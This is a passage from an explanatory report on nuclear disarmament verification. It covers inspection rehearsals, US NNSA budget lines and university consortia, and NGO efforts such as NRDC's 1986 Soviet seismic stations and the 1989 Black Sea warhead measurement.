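France and Germany, members of an international partnership on disarmament verification, organised the NuDiVe exercises in 2019 and 2022. Participants again simulated an inspection in a fictional country. The host team's 2022 report, published by the University of Hamburg, describes that country as wanting to show its commitment to the treaty and having already built some trust with inspectors on earlier visits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* notes that no multilateral group has verified the dismantlement of an actual warhead.

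### What the rehearsals revealed

Safety rules at weapons plants often prevent planners from putting inspectors and instruments where they would get the best evidence. During FT-34, inspectors could not handle plutonium, so they watched the host's staff analyse it. They could not use flashbulbs near high explosives, and their photographs came out badly. An American study in 1996–97 found that some disassembly rooms at the Pantex plant could hold only six operators and four observers at a time. Instruments that fire neutrons at an object are among the most informative, but the radiation they produce restricts their use in American and British weapons plants. After 15 years of joint work, the two governments described safety and security procedures as "not amenable to change".

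Participants in the UK–Norway exercise recognised that a cynical host could cite health and safety rules to keep inspectors away from sensitive areas.

Approving equipment can take longer than using it. The Trilateral working group considered letting the IAEA supply the measuring system, but estimated that the states might take up to 18 months to review it. A state that rejected the equipment might not explain why or return it. The group preferred to have the states build several copies and let the IAEA examine one. The American and British teams also found that the host's certification and the inspector's authentication interfered with each other. The June 2009 inspection in the UK–Norway exercise went smoothly, but it left out one of the slowest parts of a real inspection. The players only pretended to authenticate the inspectors' equipment because doing it properly was too difficult.

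The exercises revealed most about how the participants behaved toward each other. At Burghfield in 2002, minor disagreements grew into mistrust before the teams began to compromise. At Pantex in 2006, the hosts had scripted their answers to avoid giving away secrets, and the visitors began to wonder whether they were talking to real plant staff.

In the 2010–2011 exercise, the inspectors thought authentication was their responsibility alone and did not expect to have to justify their choices. The hosts expected an equal say, partly because a botched check could make an honest country look like a violator. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes Hauck and Russell's account, in which the inspectors found the hosts' requests "intrusive and controlling" and the inspectors' refusals made the hosts doubt that they sincerely wanted to cooperate.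 If allies who share nuclear secrets can lose confidence in each other this way, rivals probably will too unless they agree beforehand on each side's role in authentication.

In the UK–Norway exercise, by contrast, the hosts did not have enough staff to escort everyone, so inspectors were sometimes alone with the containers. The hosts were supposed to take all the measurements under the plan, but because of a misunderstanding the inspectors took them. Some British players admitted they had not read a document setting out changes to the plan.

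The hosts were friendly, so none of this caused a quarrel. Cliff and colleagues think the evidence justified only some confidence that the warhead had been dismantled, and that the hosts' openness helped to turn this into "high confidence". Nobody in that exercise was trying to cheat, so it provides little evidence about whether the same inspectors would have caught a dishonest host. FT-34 provides much better evidence on that question.

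### Why treaties have not used this work

The later exercises took place while new agreements with inspections were becoming rare. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. It counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. The decline fits the treaty record, but the exact totals may be unreliable because the analysis came out of a two-day research event and lists SALT, which had no inspectors, among the achievements of the inspection era.

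The history of these exercises mostly supports the view that politics decides whether a treaty uses them. In 1967 the American government did not need to know whether the weapons were real, because its proposal concerned quantities of material. The later treaties limited missiles and bombers, so they did not need a test for warheads either. The Trilateral Initiative came closest to being used, but it ended when two new administrations lost interest. Political conditions are worse now. Perry World House (2026) reports that nuclear-armed states are responding to growing risks by investing in deterrence, and that the 2026 NPT review conference ended without an agreed document.

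Immature methods are a weaker explanation for the whole period, but they mattered while the Trilateral Initiative had political support. Both governments backed the project when it began in 1996, and the equipment was still unfinished when they stopped in 2002. Mayhew argues that governments neglect the technical work when they see no prospect of an agreement, and that when a prospect appears, it may vanish before the work is done. Finished equipment might have helped the IAEA start monitoring at Mayak or Savannah River before the change of governments, but it would not have settled the dispute over pits and melted balls or secured the permission the Russian negotiator needed.

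A more cynical explanation is that governments pay for verification research because it looks like progress on disarmament without requiring them to give up any weapons. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Norway and the United Kingdom presented their work to the 2010 NPT review conference as a contribution to the treaty's disarmament obligation. Lord Browne, the British defence secretary when the project began, later said that nuclear-armed states had needed to be seen to advance disarmament. Cliff and colleagues report that one important British aim was to teach other states how complicated dismantlement is, and that workable inspection procedures were seen as a bonus. Shea warned that reviving the Trilateral Initiative purely as a study would attract support because it committed nobody to anything, and that the initiative might become "a perpetual experiment".

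The suspicion fits the other cases less well. FT-34 was secret, so it could not have impressed the public or other governments. If the Trilateral Initiative had been useful as cover, the two governments could have kept it going cheaply instead of closing it. To show that research replaced disarmament, a critic would also need evidence that a government would have given up more weapons without the research, and the record of these exercises contains none. Cliff and colleagues cite the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who found that some past attempts to take the politics out of arms control verification were "cynical strategies" for a better bargaining position and others were sincere.

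Defenders of the work reply that it keeps tools and trained people ready. Mayhew points to the laboratories that kept developing the Trilateral equipment after 2002 as proof that technical work can continue without a negotiation. Mayhew and colleagues also worry that negotiators' skills may fade while there is nothing to negotiate. In the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), eleven states welcomed the Quad and NuDiVe for building the capacity to verify disarmament around the world.

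The American and British exercises give this reply some support. The two sides mistrusted each other at Burghfield in 2002 but were negotiating professionally by 2006, because both had learned from the first attempt and brought experienced negotiators. But skills and findings last only if some organisation preserves them. FT-34 recommended a dedicated dismantlement building in 1969, and American officials were recommending one again almost thirty years later. Cliff and colleagues found in 2010 that nobody had ever brought together the results of all these exercises.

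## How the United States funded laboratories and universities

Verification researchers often work for years with no agreement to verify, so they need a funder who will pay them anyway. In the United States, the main funder is now the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the Department of Energy that also maintains the country's warheads. Congress gave its nonproliferation programmes $2.37 billion for 2026. Much of this pays for securing radioactive material, catching smugglers and preparing for nuclear emergencies. About a third goes to a research office. Only a small part of the total pays for developing methods that an inspector could use on a rival's warheads.

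### From a need to a prototype

The research office works for other parts of the government. According to *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2025), the Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal 2026, the office coordinates its goals with the officials responsible for nonproliferation, nuclear warfighting, counterterrorism and emergency response. The NNSA's partners include the intelligence agencies, which want to know what other countries are building, and the State Department, which negotiates treaties. The NNSA groups their needs into a few broad budget lines, such as "Proliferation Detection", and Congress sets the funding for each.

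Laboratories propose projects in short documents called white papers. On a poster from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), Katelyn Anderson, a fellow in the research office, describes reviewing white papers for technical merit. Once a project is under way, programme managers and potential users review it before each major decision, such as whether to move from exploratory research to developing a product. The GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reported in 2002 that involving users improved the chances of successfully handing the technology over to them. If the project succeeds, the laboratory builds a prototype, tests it in the field and passes it to a user.

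Universities usually become involved before the national laboratories. When NNSA (2024) announced two university awards, its head of nonproliferation, Jeff Chamberlin, said the plan is for university groups to develop a concept, for the national laboratories to test and improve it, and for private companies to eventually adopt it.

This sequence is easiest to complete when a user has already agreed to take the product. The research office builds satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, as the Vela satellites did, and delivers them on a schedule negotiated with the US Space Force. The sensors help monitor test bans, but the military also needs them for nuclear warfighting, whether or not a treaty is in force. A device for confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead has no committed user until a treaty requires such a device.

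### How the money divides

The latest figures come from the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The amounts are in millions of dollars:

| Budget line | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation detection | 305.7 | 300.0 | 296.2 |
| Nuclear detonation detection | 309.5 | 309.0 | 318.4 |
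| Forensics (tracing the origin of material or a device) | 37.8 | 37.8 | 30.0 |
| Stewardship of skills and facilities | 124.9 | 162.0 | 174.4 |
| **Research office, total** | **777.9** | **808.8** | **819.0** |
| Monitoring and verification, in the separate arms control office | 118.1 | 102.8 | 104.0 |

Detonation detection covers the satellite sensors and research on seismic waves and radioactive traces. The department wants the 2027 increase mainly to get better at detecting small tests that states try to hide.

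Proliferation detection covers foreign production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the development of weapons. It also includes research on tracking foreign warheads through assembly, transport, storage and dismantlement. This overlaps with disarmament verification, but the department lists warfighting and intelligence among the uses and wants to be able to track warheads "irrespective of treaties or agreements", so the methods have to work without the host country's cooperation.

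The arms control office is mainly responsible for cooperative inspection of warheads. The budget doesn't show how much this work costs, because the monitoring and verification line also pays for support to IAEA safeguards, monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme and work on chemical weapons. The request for that line is $104 million, so the office could spend at most that much of it on warheads, and probably spends much less. Between 2025 and 2026, funding for the line fell 13 percent, while funding for the research office rose 4 percent.

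This funding is small compared with the NNSA's spending on nuclear weapons. For 2027 the Department of Energy requested $27.4 billion for nuclear weapons activities, 35 percent more than their regular funding in 2026. It requested $2.39 billion for nonproliferation, an increase of 1 percent. That increase depends on an extra $154 million for counterterrorism and emergency response, since the other nonproliferation programmes would lose $194 million between them. Some members of Congress have raised the proposed cuts in hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. For 2026, Congress gave the nonproliferation programmes about $82 million more than the administration requested.

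### Why the weapons laboratories do the work

To test a warhead detector properly, researchers need a warhead, or at least a realistic amount of plutonium or enriched uranium. They also need security clearances, because the readings might reveal secrets. The weapons laboratories already have the material, the guarded buildings and the cleared staff. Researchers elsewhere have had to use small radioactive sources or metal cubes instead.

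The laboratories and plants have different specialities:

- **Los Alamos**, which hosted the demonstration for Russian officials in 2000, has also organised measurements on weapons-usable material for students, as it describes in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *NCERC Provides Unique Opportunities for University Student Researchers*.
- **Sandia** develops radiation detectors, ground-based monitoring and remote sensing, and also works on safeguards and arms control, according to a recruiting presentation by Sandia National Laboratories.
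- **Oak Ridge** builds computer models of uranium enrichment plants and trains students on the instruments that safeguards inspectors use.
- **Pantex** has a test facility for warhead monitoring.
- **The Nevada site**, where the United States tested its weapons, has a building called the Device Assembly Facility in which researchers can measure weapons-usable material.

Some of the research needs no nuclear material. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) describes software that the research office funded at several laboratories. PNNL trained a language model to sort scientific abstracts into 60 disciplines, which could help analysts follow research in other countries. Los Alamos compared programs that classify satellite images.

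Such tools are hard to test because the events they should detect are rare. Researchers at Oak Ridge checked whether an image model relied on the vertical stripes that experts look for in a chart of signal frequencies. It sometimes did, but only because its training on everyday photographs led it to mistake the stripes for curtains.

The budget has a stewardship line because the laboratories have been losing practical knowledge. The United States has cut back its weapons programme and its production of nuclear fuel since the Cold War, so fewer laboratory staff have run an enrichment process or worked on weapons development. The NNSA worries that staff without this experience will be unable to recognise the same work abroad. It is building small working versions of enrichment, uranium conversion and weapon-component processes where staff can learn. The department describes its uranium conversion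 project partly as a way to pass on knowledge before the country loses it permanently.

The laboratories need a foreign partner for authentication, however, because a rival's inspectors have little reason to trust a device that only Americans with security clearances have tested.

### The university consortia

Since the early 2010s the NNSA has also paid university consortia to do basic research with the laboratories and train future staff. One university leads each consortium, which usually receives $5 million a year for five years. The agency announced an early award to the University of California, Berkeley, in *SUCCESS PIPELINE to Pair Leading Universities with National Laboratories*. A Berkeley-led group received its fourth award in December 2025 (NNSA, 2025).

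| Award | Lead university | Amount | Partners | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Michigan | $25 million | 12 universities, 9 laboratories | Treaty verification |
| 2019 | Michigan | $25 million | 14 universities, 13 laboratories | Detecting nuclear materials, secret facilities and explosions |
| 2019 | Georgia Tech | $25 million | 12 universities | Detecting the production of nuclear materials |
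| 2024 | Georgia Tech | Up to $25 million | 12 universities, 12 laboratories | Basic science for nonproliferation |
| 2024 | Tennessee | Up to $25 million | 15 universities, 8 laboratories | Basic science for nonproliferation |
| 2025 | Berkeley | $25 million | 9 universities, 6 laboratories | Nuclear physics, chemistry, materials and radiation detection |

Each member's share of an award is modest. Clair Sullivan, a radiation detection expert at the University of Illinois, expected $750,000 over five years from the first Michigan award (Mumm, 2014, *Sullivan has Share in Grants for Verifying Nuclear Arms Control*). The three awards of 2024 and 2025 together cost at most $15 million a year, about 5 percent of the budget line for proliferation detection.

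In *The Consortium for Verification Technology Model for University and National Laboratory Collaboration*, Sara Pozzi, who directed both Michigan consortia, explains how the first one connected students with the laboratories. Students interned at the laboratories, some for a year or two while they prepared their theses. Students in a safeguards course spent a week at Oak Ridge measuring fissile samples and nuclear material inside pipes and valves. Laboratory scientists came to the universities for a week or two to teach and sit on dissertation committees. In 2017, two of them, from Livermore and Sandia, taught a whole course at Michigan on dismantling nuclear weapons.

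The consortium also ran the first university-led experiments on the most tightly guarded category of nuclear material, at the Device Assembly Facility in Nevada. By June 2017, after almost three years, it had produced 45 graduates and 109 journal articles.

Disarmament verification was one of the consortium's six research areas. Its members included Princeton and MIT, where physicists developed zero-knowledge measurements of warheads. The consortium was not responsible for all of that work, since the Princeton proposal appeared in June 2014, a few months before the period for which Pozzi counts the consortium's output. But it gave the researchers a common programme with the weapons laboratories, and some of them went to work there. Jayson Vavrek, who co-wrote MIT's 2016 paper on warhead verification, later moved to a national laboratory.

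The second Michigan consortium was larger. By March 2023 it had supported 308 students, who had earned 136 degrees, including 30 doctorates, according to the Consortium for Monitoring, Technology, and Verification's *2023 Newsletter* (2023). It had also published 129 journal articles. But disarmament verification was no longer a separate research area. The three areas were basic physics, signals of nuclear activity and the monitoring of explosions.

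Some members continued to work on the subject. In March 2023 a Princeton team supplied the gamma-ray detector for a United Nations experiment at a former military site in Switzerland, where mock inspectors had to confirm that no nuclear weapons were present.

The future of the Michigan group is unclear. It was still holding events in 2025, but the Department of Energy plans to support only three consortia on proliferation detection in 2027, plus one on forensics. The Georgia Tech, Tennessee and Berkeley awards would fill those three places. If so, the NNSA has let the consortium it founded for treaty verification lapse while renewing consortia with broader scientific aims.

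### What reviewers found missing

In 2014 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, argued that Cold War experience was no longer an adequate guide. Its report, *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies*, points out that knowledge of nuclear technology had spread widely and that states had become better at hiding their work because they knew how much others could see. According to the National Academies' *Summary of the Defense Science Board Task Force Report*, the task force concluded that technologies built for existing treaties would be inadequate for future monitoring.

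The task force wanted the government to combine many indirect signs of a country's civil and military nuclear activity, not only check its compliance with a treaty. It recommended borrowing surveillance and data analysis methods from counterterrorism, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Science Board Urges Expanded Global Monitoring*. It also called for a single national strategy and more cooperation agreements. These recommendations mostly favoured monitoring that one country can do by itself. Inspectors could use better intelligence to decide where to look for undeclared warheads, but not to confirm the contents of a sealed container.

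Congress then asked the NNSA several times for a detailed monitoring and verification plan, and later commissioned a study from the National Academies. The study's interim report, *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), found that the NNSA had taken significant steps since 2014 to preserve important capabilities. It also recommended an expert board to plan 10 to 20 years ahead or more, with members who know the agencies, laboratories, universities, industry and the people who use the technology.

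The NNSA spent $1 billion on nonproliferation research and technology projects in fiscal years 2012 to 2015. The GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2017) examined how much of the research was used. In a sample of 91 projects, 88 had made technical progress, 33 had passed their results to users, and 17 of those 33 had produced something in use at the time. One was a uranium enrichment monitor that inspectors used in Iran, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 21 No. 6*.

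Seventeen out of 91 is not obviously a bad result for research, since many projects are meant to test uncertain ideas or build knowledge for later ones. The auditors mainly complained that the NNSA did not track results consistently and so could not show Congress what it had achieved. Without such records, an agency cannot easily tell whether an unused method would be useful under a future treaty.

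### Contacts with Russian and Chinese laboratories

The weapons laboratories could also approach their foreign counterparts as fellow specialists. American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked together on the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. In February 1992, soon after the Soviet Union broke up, the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories exchanged visits. From 1994, American laboratories signed contracts directly with Russian institutes to improve the protection and accounting of plutonium and enriched uranium.

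Scientists who knew each other could often agree on practical measures, such as locks and radiation monitors, faster than their governments could negotiate access. These contacts extended to research on warhead dismantlement, and probably helped the two countries' laboratories keep developing the Trilateral Initiative's measuring box after 2002.

The programme with China was smaller and much shorter. In the mid-1990s American laboratories began technical exchanges with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. The exchanges focused on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, and in 1998 the two sides demonstrated a system for this at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing. In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, accused China of stealing American warhead designs. China denied it and some American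 experts disputed the committee's evidence, but the exchanges ended.

Protecting nuclear material was a sensible place to start because each side could improve its own security without showing the other a weapon. A 2024 study by Ding, which Hatz summarises, compares American cooperation with Russia and with China on nuclear safety. It concludes that complex technologies require closer technical cooperation and more trust, since each side risks exposing sensitive information. Warhead verification is among the most sensitive subjects weapons scientists can discuss. The exchanges with China ended before American and Chinese scientists had built up the years of joint work that American and Russian scientists could draw on.

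### What steady funding bought

The clearest result is a supply of trained people. NNSA credits its first three consortia with nearly 500 degrees over a decade and more than 140 new careers at the national laboratories. Some of these graduates would have gone there anyway, and many work on subjects other than treaties. But the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA Awards $25M Nonproliferation R&D Grant* quotes NNSA's Anne Harrington as saying of the first Michigan award that such expertise "can take years to cultivate".

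Test sites have taken longer to establish. Field Test 34 recommended a dedicated dismantlement building in 1969. The Department of Energy's budget requests for 2026 and 2027 both include plans to complete a major refurbishment of the Pantex facility for testing and rehearsing warhead monitoring. The department says it wants to be ready for possible arms control with Russia, China or others.

The research office will probably continue, and the department plans for the office's budget to reach $887 million by 2031. Its satellites, seismic research and detection of secret weapons programmes serve military and intelligence users who need them whatever happens to treaties. Vela lasted for a similar reason. Cooperative warhead verification is less protected because it would mainly serve a treaty that doesn't exist. Its progress also depends on foreign scientists, whose participation American funding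 can't guarantee.

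## Nongovernmental organisations as organisers of research

The weapons laboratories have steady funding and warheads to measure, but their scientists can work with a rival country's scientists only when both governments agree. Private organisations have sometimes started joint work before the governments did. In 1979 American negotiators proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet side accepted a few months later. According to van der Vink and Paine, the United States had by then restricted technology exports over the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan and decided it couldn't supply the instruments. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, had a station running in Kazakhstan six weeks after signing an agreement.

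### The seismic stations of 1986

After Gorbachev began a moratorium on Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, Reagan administration officials suggested that the Soviet Union might still be carrying out small ones in secret. That autumn Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who was advising Gorbachev, told Frank von Hippel of Princeton University that a credible third party could perhaps come and check. According to *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), von Hippel found three candidates. An international association of parliamentarians could not take part unless the United States joined the moratorium, and the administration would not let a seismologist at the US Geological Survey take part. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), where the physicist Thomas Cochran had been working on a similar plan.

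In an earlier attempt, Cochran had drafted identical letters asking Reagan and Gorbachev to let private scientists monitor both countries' test sites. The plan ended when a Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also call on the United States to stop testing, as Cochran (2026) recalls in *Thomas C. Cochran Oral History*. He then approached the Soviet Academy of Sciences instead of the foreign ministry. Before going to Moscow, he and NRDC's chairman briefed the State Department, whose deputy secretary neither endorsed nor opposed the project.

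Velikhov and the chairman signed the agreement on 28 May 1986. It provided for three jointly staffed stations around the main test site in each country. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the aim was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban.

Cochran (1987) reports in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and put its first-year costs at $2.4 million. That is about a tenth of the cost of the Nevada explosion in the official 1988 experiment. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987) lists the main funders as the MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation, the Ploughshares Fund, three smaller foundations and an anonymous donor.

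The American team started with portable seismometers, mostly on loan from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. By the end of August it had three stations working, each about 200 km from the Soviet test site. Soviet workers then drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep into granite to place high-frequency instruments away from surface noise.

High frequencies matter because a distant earthquake can hide a small nuclear test at lower ones. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reproduces a Norwegian recording from 1979 in which an earthquake hides a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but the test stands out clearly between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz.

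The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and insisted on switching the stations off around each test. A military official flew in to seal the instruments, and an official had to return afterwards before the instruments could be switched back on. Delays in getting the team back to the stations kept them off about half the time that spring. NRDC had accepted in July 1986 that the research did not require recordings of weapons tests. Cochran defended the arrangement by saying that the stations were meant to show that scientists could detect secret tests, and that NRDC was now getting advance notice of explosions, which the Soviet Union had never announced before.

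The stations still recorded earthquakes, industrial blasts and American tests in Nevada. The Nevada recordings were valuable because a P-wave weakens by the same amount whichever way it travels between the two sites. Seismologists could therefore use American tests to improve the correction they applied to Soviet ones. That correction was in dispute when Washington accused Moscow of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. Cochran reported that the preliminary data, from less than a year of recording, were consistent with Soviet compliance. They were also consistent with the assumptions behind a proposed network of 40 stations, 25 of them on Soviet territory, that was meant to detect one-kiloton tests even in large caverns.

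The American half of the project went more slowly. The Reagan administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the planned sites around the Nevada test site unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the American method of measuring yields. The Soviet side refused. The two teams instead met in a California seaside town and chose the sites from slides, rock samples and geological maps. Soviet scientists did not reach Nevada until 1988.

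### A warhead on the Black Sea

Cochran and Velikhov chose their next project on the flight back from Nevada. The Soviet Union wanted to limit American cruise missiles on ships, and American negotiators objected that nobody could distinguish nuclear missiles from conventional ones without intrusive inspection. The two governments had agreed in December 1987 to run joint experiments on the problem. Cochran complained that by 1989 the American government had done nothing toward these experiments and had opposed NRDC's own.

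Soviet scientists disagreed among themselves about how far away a detector could work. One academician claimed kilometres, while a joint American-Soviet study group estimated tens of metres. In *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011), Cochran describes how they tested this on 5 July 1989. The Soviet Navy anchored the cruiser *Slava* off Yalta with a single nuclear-armed missile in its launch tubes. The head of a Soviet weapons laboratory later said that Gorbachev had made the warhead available over his strenuous objections. The four most informative of the seven experiments were these:

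| Instrument | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NRDC's germanium gamma-ray detector | On the launch tube, about 70 cm from the centre of the warhead | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Soviet neutron detectors in two helicopters | Flying past, 50 to 100 metres from the ship | Detected the warhead's plutonium at about 70 metres |
| Soviet sodium-iodide gamma-ray detector on a truck | On the deck of a vessel alongside | Picked up radioactivity in the ship's steel but not the warhead |
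| Soviet gamma-ray telescope on a truck | On shore | Failed to detect the warhead |

The hosts allowed NRDC ten minutes of measurement, and a KGB officer stood over the team to enforce the limit. By adding setup and calibration periods, the Americans collected about 24 minutes of data. They also found traces showing that the uranium had been in a reactor before enrichment.

The results supported the study group's conclusions. They also confirmed that these methods would work poorly on a warhead behind shielding or near a ship's reactor, so the results did not give negotiators a way to verify a ban on nuclear weapons at sea.

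NRDC's team concluded that the measurement was too short, and taken from too few positions, to reveal how the warhead was built. Soviet weapons scientists disputed this. Scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, then searched a library of American designs for the one that best fitted the data. Cochran heard that they had identified the general type of weapon, but he thinks this did no harm to Soviet security. NRDC had no secret designs to compare the data with, however, so it was less able than the weapons scientists to judge what the data revealed. The experiment produced the only public gamma-ray spectrum of a real warhead and gave later researchers a good reason to put an information barrier in front of the detector.

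### Whether the experiments moved governments

The seismic project had its clearest effect in the US House of Representatives. *Christopher Paine Oral History* describes how Paine, then an aide to a congressman who wanted to stop nuclear testing, set up a display about the stations in the lobby that members passed through on their way to vote. On 8 August 1986 the House voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests for a year, the first time it had adopted a binding moratorium. NRDC reported that several influential moderates had seen the stations as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to inspection were changing.

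Negotiators from the House and Senate dropped the measure that autumn, and the White House did not change its position. Paine and his allies later got Reagan to accept a staged return to test-ban talks. Paine sees the official 1988 experiment as the administration's attempt to "take away the baton" from private scientists. Congress did not stop American testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia and France had suspended their tests, so the stations can only have been a small part of the reason.

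Velikhov told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, strongly opposed admitting foreigners. When Gorbachev suggested dropping the project, Velikhov says he replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there."

The written record suggests a more orderly decision. In *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), the CPSU Central Committee approved the project on 9 July, the day the first station opened. It endorsed a memo of 25 June from six officials, including the foreign and defence ministers, and told the party's propaganda department to promote the stations as a new Soviet move. The leadership had therefore been considering the matter for at least two weeks by the time the Americans reached Kazakhstan, though Velikhov may still have taken a real risk in signing first.

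The dates only partly support the view that Soviet leaders had already decided. Gorbachev had stopped testing and had said that verification would not be an obstacle, so he already wanted a test ban. But the memo came four weeks after Velikhov and NRDC signed their agreement, so the leaders were responding to a plan that outsiders had brought them, at a time when the American government was offering nothing similar.

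The Black Sea experiment is weaker evidence of influence. Afterwards Cochran proposed to General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that both navies store the short-range nuclear weapons from their surface ships on land. Powell argued against it in December 1989, partly because nobody had found an effective way to verify it. In the autumn of 1991 the American and Soviet presidents each announced that they would remove these weapons, and both did so over the next two years without any agreed verification, despite Powell's earlier objection.

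Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, argues that networks of scientists and activists did influence Soviet arms control policy. Many observers think the activists made almost no difference and give the Reagan administration all the credit for the Cold War's end. Most of the detailed testimony about NRDC's work comes from participants, who have an obvious interest in presenting it as important. Von Hippel's own claim in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) is fairly measured. He writes that the project probably had more political impact than the test moratorium itself, because it showed that the Soviets were willing to accept monitoring on their soil before the two sides had concluded the INF Treaty.

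### Universities and workshops

Von Hippel compares independent scientists to scouts who map technical territory for the government experts who will occupy it later. His Princeton group, the Program on Science and Global Security, has mostly worked this way. In 1987 he and the physicist Roald Sagdeev set up the American-Soviet study group whose estimates the Black Sea experiment tested. They also helped found the journal *Science & Global Security* to give researchers somewhere to publish detailed technical work on arms control.

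A state might dismantle every warhead it declares and still have others, which warhead detectors cannot rule out, so inspectors also need to know how much plutonium it ever made. One of the group's ideas was to estimate this from the graphite in old reactors, a method that Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland showed was possible. Neutrons slowly change trace elements in the graphite, so inspectors can measure the change to estimate how many neutrons passed through it and, from that, how much plutonium the reactor produced. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested the method and found it accurate, but von Hippel and colleagues note that no arms control agreement has used it.

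Fetter and Cochran also tried to get a method adopted. In December 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, they took a plan for jointly verified dismantlement to workshops in Moscow and Kyiv. Ukraine had inherited thousands of Soviet warheads and was under pressure to give them up. The general in charge of the warheads would cooperate only if the American government was directly involved. Cochran recalls that the government refused because it did not want Russians near American warheads.

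Another conversation at these workshops had a much larger result. In October 1991 Thomas Neff, an MIT physicist who had studied the uranium market, suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister, that the Soviet Union dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Governments took up the idea, and between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons of weapon-grade uranium, from roughly 20,000 warheads, and American power plants bought the fuel. NRDC and its partners had done little more than bring the two men together.

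### The Nuclear Threat Initiative and VERTIC

The Nuclear Threat Initiative has made such meetings a large part of its work. The broadcaster Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded it in 2001. Turner pledged $250 million, so the organisation did not have to raise money for each new project as NRDC had. It uses private money to attract public money. In 2006 it offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett towards a reserve of reactor fuel, on condition that governments contribute another $100 million, which they did.

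In 2014 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published *Innovating Verification*, a set of reports by international groups of experts. One group studied how to check a state's first declaration of its warheads and nuclear material. Another considered what commercial satellite images, social media and members of the public could add to official monitoring. A third looked at how to prepare more countries to take part in verification, and later that year NTI helped the US State Department launch a partnership of states for this purpose.

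VERTIC, a small organisation in London, advises and comments on verification. It was the independent observer during the early years of the UK–Norway Initiative, so its staff could report the participants' mistakes and question how confident the inspectors should have been. A government reviewing its own programme has less reason to publish such criticism. But VERTIC could see the exercises only because the two governments invited it and had chosen a mock weapon with no secrets to protect.

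### Secrets, speed and money

None of these organisations can obtain a warhead by itself. NRDC got within a metre of one because Gorbachev ordered that it be given access, and its stations in Kazakhstan stopped recording whenever the Soviet military required it. An organisation that convenes officials needs less access to secrets, since officials can discuss procedures without revealing any. University physicists can design a measurement using public information, but they depend on the weapons laboratories for real material to test it on.

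Private organisations are quickest when a host is willing and their funding needs no approval. Even NRDC's six weeks depended on slower work beforehand. In the early 1980s Cochran had realised that nobody would listen to an environmentalist about nuclear weapons. With support from the Ford Foundation, he and a colleague spent years compiling reference books on nuclear arsenals, which made them credible to officials and later donors. He might not have met Velikhov without the contacts that the Federation of American Scientists had built in Moscow since 1983.

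Private organisations also find it hard to keep equipment running. After a few years Paine drafted legislation that moved the seismic project to the US Air Force, which paid the Scripps team to continue. Cochran says that once the American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together directly, NRDC was no longer needed and had to find other work.

To stay independent of governments, these organisations have relied on a few foundations. MacArthur helped to pay for the seismic stations, and Paine then wrote about the test ban on a MacArthur fellowship, so the foundation supported both the experiment and some of the commentary in its favour. In 2021 MacArthur, by then the largest private funder of nuclear policy work, announced that it would leave the field after a last round of grants. Its departure particularly threatened organisations without a large founding gift or the support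 of a university. VERTIC can seek project grants from governments, but taking more would make it more dependent on the institutions it comments on.

In 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative still publishes arms control analysis and *Science & Global Security* still appears, but the joint field experiments have had no recent equivalent. Cochran said in January 2026 that under the present leaders "you just can't do" what he did in the 1980s. He was more encouraging that July, when he, von Hippel and Sagdeev urged younger physicists to hold international workshops and watch for another opportunity.

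## The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification and the United Nations expert groups

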